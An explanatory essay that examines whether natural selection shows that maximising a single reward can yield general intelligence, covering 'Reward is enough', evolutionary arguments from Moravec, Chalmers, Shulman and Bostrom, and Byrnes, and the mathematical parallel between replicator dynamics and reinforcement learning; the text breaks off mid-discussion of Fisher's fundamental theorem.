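# Natural selection as a precedent for general intelligence from reward maximisation

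## Reward, fitness and the claim that reward is enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called reward. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Some researchers treat natural selection as a precedent because it produced human minds. If a process that favoured only reproduction led to general intelligence, the flexible ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings, then an artificial agent that maximises a single reward might develop it too.

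*Reward is enough* (2021) is a much-discussed statement of the reward side of this comparison. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton wrote it while working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. "Reward" and "fitness" are both technical terms in this debate, and much of the disagreement is about exactly what they mean.

### Reward

A small robot might move along a corridor of five squares, with a charger on the fifth. The agent is the program that chooses the robot's moves. At each step it receives an observation (the number of the square the robot is on) and picks an action (left or right). The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is −1 for any move that ends away from the charger and +10 for the move that reaches it. The reward is scalar, meaning a single number, so it has to combine everything the robot's owner cares about, which here is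 both speed and a full battery.

The agent's objective is the cumulative reward, which is the total over time. A straight run from the first square takes four moves and earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. A run that turns back once earns 5. The agent has to discover by moving that right is the correct direction. Since the large reward arrives only at the end, it also has to work out which earlier moves contributed to it.

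Silver and colleagues allow cumulative reward to be a sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. They define the agent as only the part that makes decisions and treat everything else, including the body, as the environment. On this definition, a squirrel's brain is an agent, the squirrel's stomach is part of the environment, and hunger is a signal that reaches the brain from outside.

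### Natural selection and fitness

Darwin's own illustration of natural selection, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, is a population of wolves. Some have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more offspring, and their offspring tend to have long legs too. After enough generations long legs are common. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled the reasoning down to three principles: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While these hold, Lewontin wrote, a population will evolve. (Philosophers have since found exceptions, such as populations in a stable balance between variants.)

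The principles do not require a mind, or even an organism. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA molecules. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. Faster-copying molecules like this one made up a growing share of the mixture without anything in the tube learning.

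Selection favours fitness, which is an organism's or a gene's expected success in leaving descendants or copies, usually measured relative to its rivals. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring over one full life cycle, from relative fitness, which determines a variant's expected share of the next generation. That share is the variant's present share multiplied by its relative fitness and divided by the population's average relative fitness. If long-legged wolves make up 10% of a population and leave 1.2 offspring for every 1 that other wolves leave, the average is 1.02. Ignoring the complications of sex, the expected long-legged share rises to 0.10 × 1.2 / 1.02, or about 11.8%. The actual share also depends on chance. In a classic model by the geneticist J.B.S.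 Haldane, a new mutation that raises offspring number by 1% still dies out about 98 times in 100, through bad luck while its carriers are few.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Animals acquire their abilities through two processes. The outer loop is the slow process that changes a learner's starting design, which for animals means natural selection acting on genomes. The inner loop is the faster process by which one learner changes through its own experience, and each step of the outer loop spans whole lifetimes of this learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so its brain must already have some of the necessary ability at birth. Over the following months, it learns things that no genome could contain, such as where this year's water is.

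Machine-learning researchers build the same nesting on purpose. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares evolution and individual learning to an algorithm called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. The algorithm's inner loop starts a neural network at weights θ and makes one small adjustment to reduce the error L on one task, giving new weights φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α sets the size of the step. Its outer loop searches for starting weights θ from which that one step works well across many tasks. Algorithms of this kind then discard the adjusted weights. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) explains that only information about how well those weights performed feeds back into the starting point. Similarly, a gazelle's knowledge of waterholes is not recorded in its genome, but it can help the gazelle survive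 and breed.

Learning can still steer selection. If every generation has to learn the same useful behaviour, selection favours individuals "born closer" to it, and part of the behaviour becomes genetically encoded, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. According to *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), this makes learning within a lifetime faster and more reliable, but also less flexible.

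The outer loop can also shape the signals the inner loop learns from. In *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the sensory signals an artificial agent uses to learn to avoid damage. The algorithm scores each design only after the agent has finished learning, on task performance minus a penalty for accumulated damage, so it favours designs that help the agent learn well.

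Whether something counts as learned therefore depends on whose experience is counted. A newborn gazelle has the urge to run before it has any experience of its own, so for the gazelle the urge is a prior. The urge counts as learned if the lineage's experience is included, because it results from selection among many earlier gazelles, some of which ran and some of which did not.

### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

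Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving [serving as a means to] the maximisation of reward" by an agent acting in its environment. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep hunger low, the squirrel's brain must presumably perceive which nuts are good, know something about nuts, control the body that collects them, plan where to cache them, remember the caches, and bluff about their locations to stop other animals stealing them. Researchers have usually studied such abilities as separate problems with separate objectives. If the hypothesis is right, one objective accounts for all of them and explains why the animal has them.

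Silver and colleagues claim that abilities arise without being rewarded directly, because they help an agent maximise one of many possible rewards. This is much stronger than the trivial claim that someone can write a reward for any given behaviour, such as a point for every correctly identified object. They expect the choice of reward to matter rather little, because even a simple reward can require many abilities in a complex environment. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

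The pebble example depends on the word "maximise". A machine can collect plenty of pebbles by wandering along one beach, without persuasion or industry. It needs those only if it is already trying to collect as many pebbles as the world allows. So the hypothesis, taken alone, is about what very high reward would require in a rich environment. It leaves open how any agent achieves such reward, and Silver and colleagues accept this, saying that their good agent may use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

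"Reward is enough" takes its practical evidence mostly from games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game of Go and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to capture the skills of Go one by one and struggled to fit them together. The same method then worked for chess and shogi. This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce many skills in a small closed world. Extending the result to general intelligence is an extrapolation, and "Reward is enough" presents it as one, suggesting that richer environments "could yield further, and perhaps ultimately all" of the abilities in question.

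### The reward hypothesis and the trial-and-error conjecture

Sutton had earlier proposed the similarly named reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that arise in pursuing a given goal of this kind.

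Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the claim about goals requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward which depends only on the latest experience can express the ranking if and only if it obeys five axioms. Four are standard in the theory of rational choice. The ranking must

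- compare every pair of options,
- contain no cycles,
- stay the same when one mixes an identical alternative into both sides of a comparison, and
- allow a break-even gamble between a better and a worse outcome.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

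Some goals fail these tests. A person who neither ranks justice against mercy nor is indifferent between them breaks the requirement to compare every pair. Anyone who writes a goal as a reward rules out such values, perhaps without noticing, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) partly aims to make people aware of this. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds goals with strict priorities, where no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another, and argues that agents should receive several separate rewards at once.

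The reward-is-enough hypothesis could be true even if these objections are correct. Some human goals may not be expressible as a reward, but collecting pebbles is, and maximising pebbles might still require general intelligence. The hypothesis could also be false even if rewards can express every goal, because maximising most simple rewards in most environments might require only a few narrow tricks.

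The hypothesis doesn't specify how to build the agent, but Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents which learn by trial and error in complex enough environments will in practice become generally intelligent. If this is true, they write, it offers a "complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence. They give no guarantee about sample efficiency, or how much experience an agent needs to reach a given level of skill. How fast it learns will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to generalise one way rather than another. They also grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

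The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Earning the highest rewards might require intelligence, but a learner that starts with almost nothing might need an impractical amount of experience to discover it. The conjecture is what matters to anyone who wants to build such a system. Evolution also seems to bear most directly on the conjecture, because natural selection started with very little and produced general intelligence.

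### Evolution in *Reward is enough*

"Reward is enough" discusses evolution only briefly, near the end, where it considers what else besides reward maximisation could be enough for intelligence. Evolution is one of the possible alternatives, along with others such as prediction, learning from human examples and optimisation in general, but the paper treats it as a case of reward maximisation. At an abstract level, the paper argues, natural selection maximises fitness, measured by individual reproductive success, through a method such as mutation and crossover (the recombining of parents' genes). It describes reproductive success as "one possible reward signal", which has driven the emergence of natural intelligence. It adds that designers of artificial agents can choose other signals and methods, and may end up with very different forms of intelligence.

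The passage then describes what each of the two loops may explain, without using those terms. Fitness maximisation may explain the "initial configuration" of natural intelligence, such as a human baby's brain. Trial-and-error learning from an intrinsic reward, one that arises within the animal, may explain how the baby's brain becomes an adult's. The learning still serves fitness, but the learner maximises the intrinsic reward.

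The word "reward" here covers both hunger and reproductive success, which are rather different. Hunger easily fits the definition from reinforcement learning, since a brain receives the signal from moment to moment and can learn from it. Reproductive success fits less well, because it is unclear what would receive it, or when. Vamplew and colleagues point out that organisms do not innately find reproduction itself rewarding.

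Elsewhere, the paper uses echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees to illustrate the variety of abilities that different rewards in different environments might produce. In discussing knowledge, Silver and colleagues attribute natural agents' innate knowledge to evolution and artificial agents' built-in knowledge to human design, and they suggest that richer environments and longer lives shift the balance towards learning. None of their case for the hypothesis, including the reasoning about rich environments and the results from AlphaZero, depends on evolution having succeeded. McGill University's course slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, present the whole proposal as a thought experiment and give evolution a single line. Inferring the prospects of artificial agents from evolution's success requires further premises, which Silver and colleagues do not supply.

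## The argument from evolution, premise by premise

Other writers had been supplying such premises since the 1970s. They argued that evolution's success makes human-level artificial intelligence likely, but they did not claim that maximising a reward would produce it.

### Moravec and Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, pointed out that intelligence has evolved more than once. Vertebrates and molluscs share a hydra-like ancestor with only a primitive net of nerves, yet both include species he considered intelligent. He describes a Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After several attempts, the octopus wraps three tentacles round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulls. Crows and ravens can recognise the number of objects in a group without counting for groups of up to about seven, compared with three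 or four for people. Moravec took this as a sign that intelligence "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed".

Moravec thought AI researchers mainly lacked computing power. By his estimate, the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as subtracting the average nearby brightness from each pixel, to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10, a common research computer of the time, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He believed electronics could close that gap in a decade.

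Moravec compared the development of AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that something heavier than air could fly, but early designers lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled for this reason, whereas with enough power "a shingle will fly". Once people had flown some bad aeroplanes, they could improve the aerodynamics, and within a few decades they had far surpassed the birds. He expected AI to develop the same way, with cheap computing letting researchers try crude methods and then refine them.

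A reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, questions this, arguing that current ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. Octopuses and crows are evidence that intelligence is possible, but they don't show whether researchers lack hardware or ideas. In a later book (1998), Moravec wrote that computing capacity was growing about ten million times faster than nervous systems had during evolution. That comparison doesn't settle the disagreement either, because hardware can grow that fast without anyone knowing what to run on it.

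The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the evolutionary argument into two premises and a conclusion:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution did so, people can produce human-level AI before long.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be such AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using their ability to build AI, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. The argument for the second premise is that evolution has no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

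Chalmers notes that the argument could be resisted by arguing that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. To bring out what such critics must deny, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible but the first harder to support. It is well established that evolution produced human intelligence, but the claim that it did so without extraordinary luck needs its own evidence.

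In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but worries about complexity and luck led him to give it "a secondary role". He now relied mainly on a different argument, that people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain in detail.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

One of those commentaries was by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They noticed that people were using evolution to support two different claims, and gave each its own numbered premises. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence of how hard intelligence is to find, whatever method engineers use. In outline:

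- 1′. Evolution produced human intelligence.
- 2′. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- 3′. If it is non-hard for them, engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult.
- 4′. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
- 5′. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

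Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" to mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the opposite scenario, workable designs are so rare that perhaps one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ reaches that level. Premise 2′ therefore does not follow from the fact of human evolution alone, since people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved in either scenario.

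They grant the claim that engineers will soon solve any problem that is not extremely difficult. They are more careful about premise 3′, the step from evolution to engineers. That step needs some optimism about human ingenuity, which has to come from outside the argument. Too much optimism makes evolution irrelevant, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for blind search. So the argument is useful mainly to someone who thinks engineers are at least about as capable as evolution but isn't already sure that engineers can build a mind.

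The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. It concerns genetic algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate designs, score them, and breed new candidates from the best by mixing and random change. It keeps 1′ and 2′ and continues:

- 3″. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection carried out among our ancestors.
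- 4″. So genetic algorithms will before long produce some of what evolution produced, including human-level intelligence.

This version of the argument relies on a very large amount of computing power rather than on engineers' insight. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that so much would become available. They estimated that even a century of steady hardware progress would fall short unless engineers made the search vastly more efficient. Without premise 3″, they write, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, with its more intuitive premises.

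### The reward version

None of these arguments involves a reward. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, a commentary on "Reward is enough", explicitly connects evolution to reward. It says that "Natural evolution is proof that the reward hypothesis is scientifically valid" if survival counts as the ultimate reward. The steps below are a reconstruction of roughly what this reasoning needs, and no author discussed here defends all of them in this form.

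1. Natural selection had one objective, fitness.
2. Fitness works as a reward does.
3. In a rich world, the pursuit of fitness produced general intelligence.
4. This was not a freak of luck.
5. Engineers can supply whatever else evolution needed, such as time, variety and a rich environment.

So one reward could be enough to produce general intelligence in an artificial agent.

Silver and colleagues accept the first three steps, at least at an abstract level. They don't discuss luck, and their only comment on what engineers can supply is their conjecture about trial-and-error learners.

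Moravec, Chalmers, and Shulman and Bostrom consider whether intelligence evolved by luck and whether engineers can reproduce it. Moravec cites octopuses and crows as evidence against luck, and expects faster computers to solve most of the engineering problem. Chalmers provisionally accepts that intelligence did not depend on luck and that engineers can reproduce it, on a scale of centuries. Shulman and Bostrom find moderate to strong support for the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, depending on how one reasons about observers, but they doubt that engineers can get enough computing power to repeat evolution's search. None of the three arguments requires fitness to resemble a reward, so rejecting that resemblance does not refute them.

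Shulman and Bostrom also raise a difficulty for the claim that pursuing fitness in a rich world produces general intelligence. Selection often works against intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and may take longer to mature, and in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough for its learning to pay off. Shulman and Bostrom find this encouraging, because engineers could select for intelligence directly and avoid the waste. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that intelligence will emerge from maximising a reward that doesn't measure it, such as a pebble count. The Earth holds some 4–6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. Natural selection produced both, and prokaryotes do very well without brains. Rich worlds evidently contain many ways of scoring highly, most of which don't involve general intelligence.

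TechTalks accepts the theory but raises engineering problems. A simulation that starts with the first life, four billion years ago, would need enormous computing power and a precise description of the early Earth, which nobody has. Starting with our primate ancestors, eight million years ago, would save time, but programmers would have to specify millions of interdependent species. Chalmers answers objections of this kind by arguing that artificial evolution only has to resemble natural evolution in the respects that matter, and may take a quite different route. This is reasonable, but engineers would still have to find out which respects matter.

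### Possible, feasible or best

"One reward could be enough" might mean that maximising one reward could produce general intelligence in principle, that people could feasibly build it this way, or that this is the best way to build it. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to argue for the weakest and then rely on the strongest.

The claim that reward maximisation can produce general intelligence requires the least evidence. If fitness works as a reward does, then a single success is enough to show that it's possible, even if that success was a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident. But this shows it only for fitness, and the agent described by Silver and colleagues is rewarded for collecting pebbles. Fitness is relative, so a wolf that hunts as well as its grandparents did can still lose out to faster neighbours. A pebble count involves no such competition, so an agent that settles for wandering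 along one beach has no rival to push it further. Evolution does not establish that pebbles are as good an objective as offspring. That conclusion requires Silver and colleagues' separate claim that the choice of reward matters rather little.

To show that the pebble agent is feasible, one also has to rule out that evolution produced intelligence only by extreme luck, and say where the agent's experience will come from. A simulated beach takes little compute, but an agent there has no people to persuade and no way to found a company. A robot on a real beach could get the experience it needs, but too slowly. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that robots learning in the physical world at ordinary speed might take millions of years to repeat important evolutionary developments. They think a specially designed artificial environment, perhaps one that favours abstract reasoning over fast reflexes,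 would work better than a copy of nature. If so, producing general intelligence depends less on the reward and much more on the people who design the environment.

Evolution doesn't show whether reward maximisation is the best route to general intelligence, because it provides no comparison with the alternatives. A person who wanted as many pebbles as possible would probably start with a system that had already learned about beaches, lorries and company law from human writing, which was not available to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the evolution of human intelligence shows that genetic algorithms are one way to produce it, but not that they are the only way or the easiest.

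The history of flight separates the three conclusions. Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but nobody in 1700 could build an aeroplane. Aeroplanes became feasible largely because of engines, about which birds offered no evidence. Engineers borrowed some ideas from birds, but they worked out the principles of flight and built something different, without copying evolution's process. The comparison therefore supports Moravec's confidence that people can match what evolution did, but not the idea that they should do it evolution's way.

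### Human design in evolution's place

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this last point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The picture he rejects has three parts. An automated outer search finds an inner algorithm. The search, and not a human designer, does the bulk of the design work. And the inner algorithm is intelligent on its own, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for a few generations of descendants to evolve. Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence to come from a process with at most two of these features. He prefers an analogy that he calls "genome = code":

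| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| --- | --- |
| The genome | The code that people write to build and train an agent |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training the agent |
| An adult's thought and behaviour | The trained agent |

Evolution is missing from the table because engineers have taken over its role. Byrnes argues partly from precedent. The builders of flapping machines, the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first walking robots took ideas from animals, but none of them ran an automated search over body plans. Learning algorithms have a similar history. People wrote every method in the complicated combination that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and left at most a few settings to automatic adjustment.

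Byrnes expects the pattern to hold because automated design works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture many details about what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, takes a lot of computation to test, since a single run may occupy a cluster of computers for weeks. Byrnes also thinks it is fairly simple, because it relies on general principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

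Those who favour automated search can dispute both points. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a good test of a candidate might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. Nobody knows how much of the human brain's ability to learn comes from a few general principles and how much from many specific adaptations. If there are many, people may struggle to write them by hand, and a search looks more attractive.

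They can also point out that machines already learn how to learn. Byrnes replies that meta-learning research, as he understands it, only adjusts parameters inside an algorithm that people designed. This is true of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, where the outer loop finds only the starting weights. His reply fits the language model GPT-3 less well. He concedes that an automated search produced the trained model, and that the model is in a sense a learning algorithm, since its later layers apply what its earlier layers have picked up. He sets it aside because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence. If he is wrong, automated search can design a general learner.

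Byrnes's view is compatible with the conjecture of Silver and colleagues. He finds it plausible that people will write a learning algorithm, attach a reward function and end up with general intelligence, but he rejects evolution as a model of that process. On his analogy, training an agent corresponds to a childhood, and the millions of years of selection before it correspond to the engineers' work on the code. If so, evolution's success is not evidence that training will work from whatever code the engineers happen to have, because they first have to write something that does the job of the genome.

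### Silver's and Sutton's companies

Two of the authors of "Reward is enough" have since founded companies on the idea of learning from experience. David Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. As Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports, the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe what Silver calls a "superlearner", which would discover everything it knows for itself, from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs. "No pre-training. No imitation", they write. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a vast body of mostly human text.)

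Another investor, EQT Ventures, appeals to evolution explicitly in *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*. It writes that current AI learns from what people have already produced, but evolution had no intelligence to copy. Evolution had only agents acting in the world, "with survival as the feedback", and over billions of years this led to minds that do mathematics on about twenty watts. EQT Ventures concludes that "maybe intelligence does not have to begin by imitating intelligence". That possibility is well supported, but it is a weak reason to expect the method to beat imitation, which EQT Ventures itself says has "worked astonishingly well". The twenty watts also cover only the running of a finished brain, not the energy used in the search that produced it. Huang and Lin's superlearner would also differ from evolved animals because it would learn "in a world built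 to teach it".

Richard Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, so the agent has to keep revising that knowledge wherever it is. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Training it on artificial data would first require human experts to work out which data to generate, but the drone could learn from its own flights without them.

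Sutton's case in the interview rests on how minds ordinarily work rather than on products of natural selection such as a bat's echolocation. "All learning is continual", he says. "We always act and we learn." This fits his background. In an earlier conversation, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he traces his work on reinforcement learning to animal learning theory, the psychology of how rats, pigeons and other animals learn from reward and punishment. He also limits the claim in the title of the 2021 paper: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

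Animal learning is in some ways a better precedent than evolution. We can observe it directly, it takes months or years, and it has happened too often to be a fluke. But no animal starts from nothing, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has objected to Sutton. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge", Sutton tells Sequoia. He expects that people will one day copy an experienced robot, so that the copy starts with everything the original learned and carries on learning. Natural selection does not pass on learned knowledge in this way, so a young gazelle has to find the waterholes again for itself.

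## Is fitness a reward signal?

Silver and colleagues call reproductive success "one possible reward signal". There is a good mathematical reason to take the phrase literally. The equation biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population also describes how some learning agents change their behaviour.

### Two equations with the same form

The replicator equation describes a large population made up of several types that breed true. If xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is that type's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness, then

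dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type's share grows while its fitness is above average and shrinks while it is below. Suppose that 10% of the bacteria in a flask belong to a fast strain, which grows at 0.6 per hour, and the rest to a slow strain, which grows at 0.5 per hour. The average growth rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51 per hour. The fast strain's share therefore begins to rise at 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.51) = 0.009 per hour, or 0.9 percentage points per hour.

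Now take an agent with two levers. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is to pull the left lever with probability 0.1 and the right lever with probability 0.9. The left lever pays 0.6 on average and the right lever 0.5. The agent learns by one of the oldest rules in the field, Cross learning. After each pull, it moves the probability of the lever it pulled part of the way towards 1, by a fraction equal to the reward times a small learning rate α. A left pull raises the probability of "left" by α × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54α. A right pull lowers it by α × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05α. Since the agent pulls left 10% of the time, the average change is 0.1 × 0.54α − 0.9 × 0.05α = 0.009α. That is the figure for the flask, multiplied by the learning rate. In general, if π(a) is the probability of action a, r(a) its average reward and r̄ the agent's average over all its actions, the expected change is

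Δπ(a) = α π(a)(r(a) − r̄).

According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), Börgers and Sarin proved that Cross learning becomes equivalent to the replicator equation as its steps shrink towards zero. A type corresponds to an action, its share of the population to the probability of choosing that action, and its fitness to the action's average reward. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that picking a random individual from the population is then equivalent to picking a random action from the policy. So the learner in this comparison is the whole population, and an individual, such as a single bacterium, corresponds to one action the learner takes.

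Not every learning algorithm matches the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the standard policy-gradient method, which underlies much of modern reinforcement learning, contains an extra factor of π(a) that holds back rare actions. In the lever example, this method would raise the probability of "left" at only 0.00162α, less than a fifth of the replicator rate. A gradient is the direction in which small changes raise a score fastest. Using a "natural" gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, restores the match. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the replicator equation from the natural gradient in a few lines. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes the strongest claim: "Fitness gradients are what selection implicitly and automatically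 computes."

All this holds for types that breed true and have fixed fitness. Under those conditions, selection improves a population much as a simple learner improves its policy. Real organisms mostly don't meet these conditions, and the intelligence people want to explain belongs to individual animals, not populations.

### Five differences

**No organism receives its fitness as an input.** A squirrel's brain gets signals of hunger, but no running estimate of how many descendants the squirrel can expect. This hardly matters if the learner is the population, because each organism is then like an action, such as pulling a lever, and it is the agent that receives the reward, not the action. Similarly, in evolution strategies, algorithms that try random changes to a system's parameters and move towards those that scored well, the candidates don't receive their scores. The lack of a fitness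 signal matters much more if the learner is the squirrel, which learns from innate rewards such as relief from hunger, because what reduces hunger need not increase the number of its descendants. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, makes the related point that evolution yields a phenotype, the general design that members of a species share, whereas a training run yields one particular AI system.

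People write reward functions for artificial agents, but nothing in nature calculates fitness. Births and deaths change a population's make-up directly. Biologists calculate fitness afterwards, in different ways for different purposes. An earlier work that Smith and colleagues cite distinguishes five such purposes, including predicting changes in gene frequency and rating the performance of individual organisms. The forum post adds that fitness is not a count of DNA molecules. An animal with spare copies of its DNA in every cell would have more copies of its genes but no more offspring.

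**Fitness, like some rewards in reinforcement learning, is known only after the fact.** A wolf's surviving pups can't be counted until it has had them, and AlphaZero received its reward only at the end of each game. Natural selection and reinforcement learning differ more in how much of a life they can use once it is over. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, note that evolutionary algorithms discard the record of what an agent saw and did, and keep only the final score. A wolf that hunts well for two years but drowns before breeding contributes nothing to the spread of good hunting. A reinforcement learner could still learn from the successful hunts. This separates natural selection from most reinforcement learning, though not from evolution strategies, which also score whole lives.

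**Fitness is relative to rivals.** If a poison lowers the growth rates of both bacterial strains by 0.7 per hour, to −0.1 and −0.2, both die off, but the faster strain's share still rises at 0.009 per hour. A population can go on adapting in this sense until it is extinct. Many learners are also unaffected by the general level of reward, because they compare each action with an average. Hennes and colleagues observe that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the policy unchanged. But a learner's average is taken over its own alternatives, while an organism's is taken over other organisms. In games such as Go, winning also means beating a rival, so this difference separates fitness only from rewards that don't involve rivals, such as a count of pebbles.

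**Fitness changes as the population changes.** Long legs are less of an advantage to a wolf once every wolf has them. Reinforcement learning has the same problem in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that if the other players never change their policies, each agent faces an ordinary learning problem with a fixed best policy. Once the others learn as well, the best policy changes, and the usual guarantees that learning will settle on it no longer apply.

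In an example from Hennes and colleagues, a learner plays matching pennies, winning when it chooses the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third option, which always loses. Standard policy-gradient learning adapted so slowly after the switch that its shortfall relative to always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, a method whose small-step limit is the replicator equation. Rivals' changing behaviour is therefore no reason to deny that selection resembles learning, and a rule resembling selection may even handle it better.

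**Much genetic change is neutral.** Variants that neither help nor harm become common or disappear by chance. This drift makes selection noisy, but many reinforcement learners are noisy too, because they update from limited samples of experience. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, the number of experiences an agent averages before each update. Quadrupling the batch halves the fluctuations, much as quadrupling a population halves the random change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next. The noise can be useful. In a simulated stag hunt, a game with one good and one bad stable outcome, learners with small batches escaped from the bad one sooner.

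### Does selection maximise fitness?

Suppose again that the strains in the flask keep their growth rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The average growth rate can only rise, and it rises at a speed equal to the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean). At the start, this is 0.1 × 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0009. A direct calculation gives the same result. The fast strain's share of the population increases by 0.009 per hour, and its growth rate is 0.1 higher than the slow strain's, so the average rises at 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0009.

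In 1930 the geneticist R.A. Fisher published a far more general result, his fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the variance in fitness calculated by giving each gene a fixed average effect and adding up the effects, ignoring how genes alter one another's influence. Since a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection always makes a population fitter.

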